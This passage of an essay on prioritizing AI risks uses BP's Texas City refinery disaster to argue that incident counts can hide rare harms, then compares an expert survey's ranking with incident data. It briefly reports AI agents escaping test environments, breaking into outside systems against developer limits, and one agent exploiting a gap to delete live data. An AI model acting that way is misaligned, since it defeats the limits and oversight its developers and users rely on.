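On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review safety at its five American refineries.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge "process safety", the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. BP mistakenly took improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

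Injuries and explosions have largely different causes. Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Explosions come from problems such as corrosion, excessive pressure and faulty alarms. Handrails and careful driving prevent many injuries but don't stop pipes from corroding. BP did reduce injuries, but that gave very little information about the risk of a disaster.

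The government had made a similar mistake. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), a report on the official investigation, describes how the federal workplace safety agency focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to others. In effect, the agency prioritized the most frequent harms.

It would be wrong to conclude that the disaster came without warning. Texas City had two other fatal accidents in 2004. The final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also covers earlier incidents involving the refinery's blowdown system, which disposed of vented liquids and vapours, and a "key risk" for 2005 that read "Texas City kills someone". But the panel found that BP's system probably led to underreporting of near misses. Staff also combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up, so senior managers no longer saw separate figures for each refinery. The most useful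 evidence was therefore incomplete by the time it reached the people in charge. (The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, so its findings don't prove that better measurement would have prevented it.)

A count of AI scams, like BP's injury rate, could fall while a different risk grows. Scams could drop by half because banks had improved their checks, even as AI agents became more likely to break out of their test environments. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to measure instead. Engineers knew which pipes and alarms to inspect because refineries had exploded before, but for some AI risks, researchers don't yet know which near misses are important.

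### An unseen risk is not necessarily a large one

These objections show that the record can't rule out a severe and unfamiliar harm, but not that such a harm is likely. The 0.2% in the calculation is an upper limit, and a true share of zero fits the data equally well. If the attack on infrastructure in the invented example happened once in 10,000 years instead of once in 100, its average cost would be $10 million a year, a twentieth of the cost of fraud. The two rates lead to opposite priorities, but a few decades of incident reports could not show which is correct.

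Pointing out that a risk is unseen also doesn't help rank it against other unseen risks. Anyone can describe a catastrophe that has no entries in the databases and imagine a loss large enough to outweigh all fraud. People who fear AI-designed viruses and people who fear an AI-driven financial crash could each claim the whole budget with the same argument.

To choose between them, a government needs other evidence, such as a well-understood mechanism, experiments or near misses. This evidence is stronger for misalignment than it was a few years ago, because the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 showed that models sometimes ignore the limits their developers set. But those incidents did limited damage, and a catastrophe would require several further steps that nobody has observed.

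Mengesha and colleagues say the evidence is too thin to estimate a harm if the highest plausible estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, or if experts can't agree on a range. In those cases, the analyst should decline to give an estimate and report this as a finding, which prevents a guess from passing as a measurement. But a finance ministry still has to divide its budget, and if it gives nothing to the harms that analysts decline to estimate, it is treating them as if they were zero.

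### What experts rank highest

Governments can also ask specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

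The experts assessed the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, so their answers can be compared with the tracker's counts. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would continue as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

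The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity and, for each, the share of the tracker's incidents that fall in its MIT domain.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions | Domain's share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21%, mostly unreliable systems |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 38%, mostly fraud and manipulation |
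| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 2% |
| Competitive pressure among developers and states | 16.6% | 7% | 2% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 13% |

The two rankings are very different and agree mainly on false information. Fraud and targeted manipulation are common in the tracker but are not among the experts' five most severe risks. They are also not among the five risks that experts most often named in their top three concerns, a list headed by weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and concentration of power (24%). Concentration of power and competitive pressure hardly appear in the tracker, partly because neither happens on a particular day.

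The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, more than they gave false information. It is still outside the top five because Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. In that average, the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" counts the same as any other, although the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold from each level to the next. A government that cared mainly about the worst outcomes would rank misalignment higher.

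The experts' probabilities call for more caution than their ranking. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because their survey did not ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

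The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests, because ordinary harms can add up to it. One expert doubted that practical precautions could keep the cost of biased decisions below $20 billion a year, which would come to $100 billion over five years. The survey's potential catastrophes therefore include some everyday harms as well as exotic ones.

The experts may also be unusually worried. They work on AI risk, some of them volunteered for the survey, and each rated only risks within their own expertise. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that participants in forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for a far worse outcome, about 800 million deaths. The experts disagreed most about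 risks without a history, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. This is true if the 10% is roughly right. One of the frameworks it cites is for dams, whose engineers can draw on past failures and physical models, but the AI figures are averages of opinion.

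The survey had no questions about how well particular precautions work or what they cost. A cheap rule that prevents a common, moderate harm may be a better use of the next million dollars than research on a catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent. Neither the experts' ranking nor the databases can show which is the better use.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some precautions are worth taking whichever ranking is right. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe a guide for policymakers that doesn't depend on reliable probabilities. It recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to adapt as knowledge improves. Several practical measures fit this description:

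- **Narrow permissions for AI agents.** An agent that cannot delete live data cannot do so by mistake, in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, or on the orders of a hacker who has taken it over.
- **Separate backups.** They would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, and they also help after ransomware or a larger attack.
- **Confirmation of large payments through a second channel.** Calling back on a known number defeats today's cloned voices and would still work against much better ones.
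- **Activity logs and reports of near misses.** Investigators need the same records to explain an ordinary error as to discover that an agent evaded its controls.

NotPetya, for example, spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, so the routine updates that stop ordinary break-ins would also have reduced the damage from this very unusual attack.

Developers can also protect against several risks at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so better safeguards on that model can reduce all three risks. Safeguards are less effective on models that people can download and modify, because users can remove many of them.

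The overlap has limits. The PocketOS agent found a gap in its restrictions, and a more capable agent would probably find more. Even with practical precautions, the experts put five risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe, including inequality and concentration of power, which no backup or password policy will fix. Other measures address only one kind of harm. Auditing a hiring program for bias can help job applicants but won't stop an agent from escaping a test environment, while stockpiling vaccines only prepares for unfamiliar harms. A government that pays only for measures with immediate, countable benefits will fund the audit but not the vaccines, so it needs to set aside some money for unfamiliar harms before it compares measures by those benefits.
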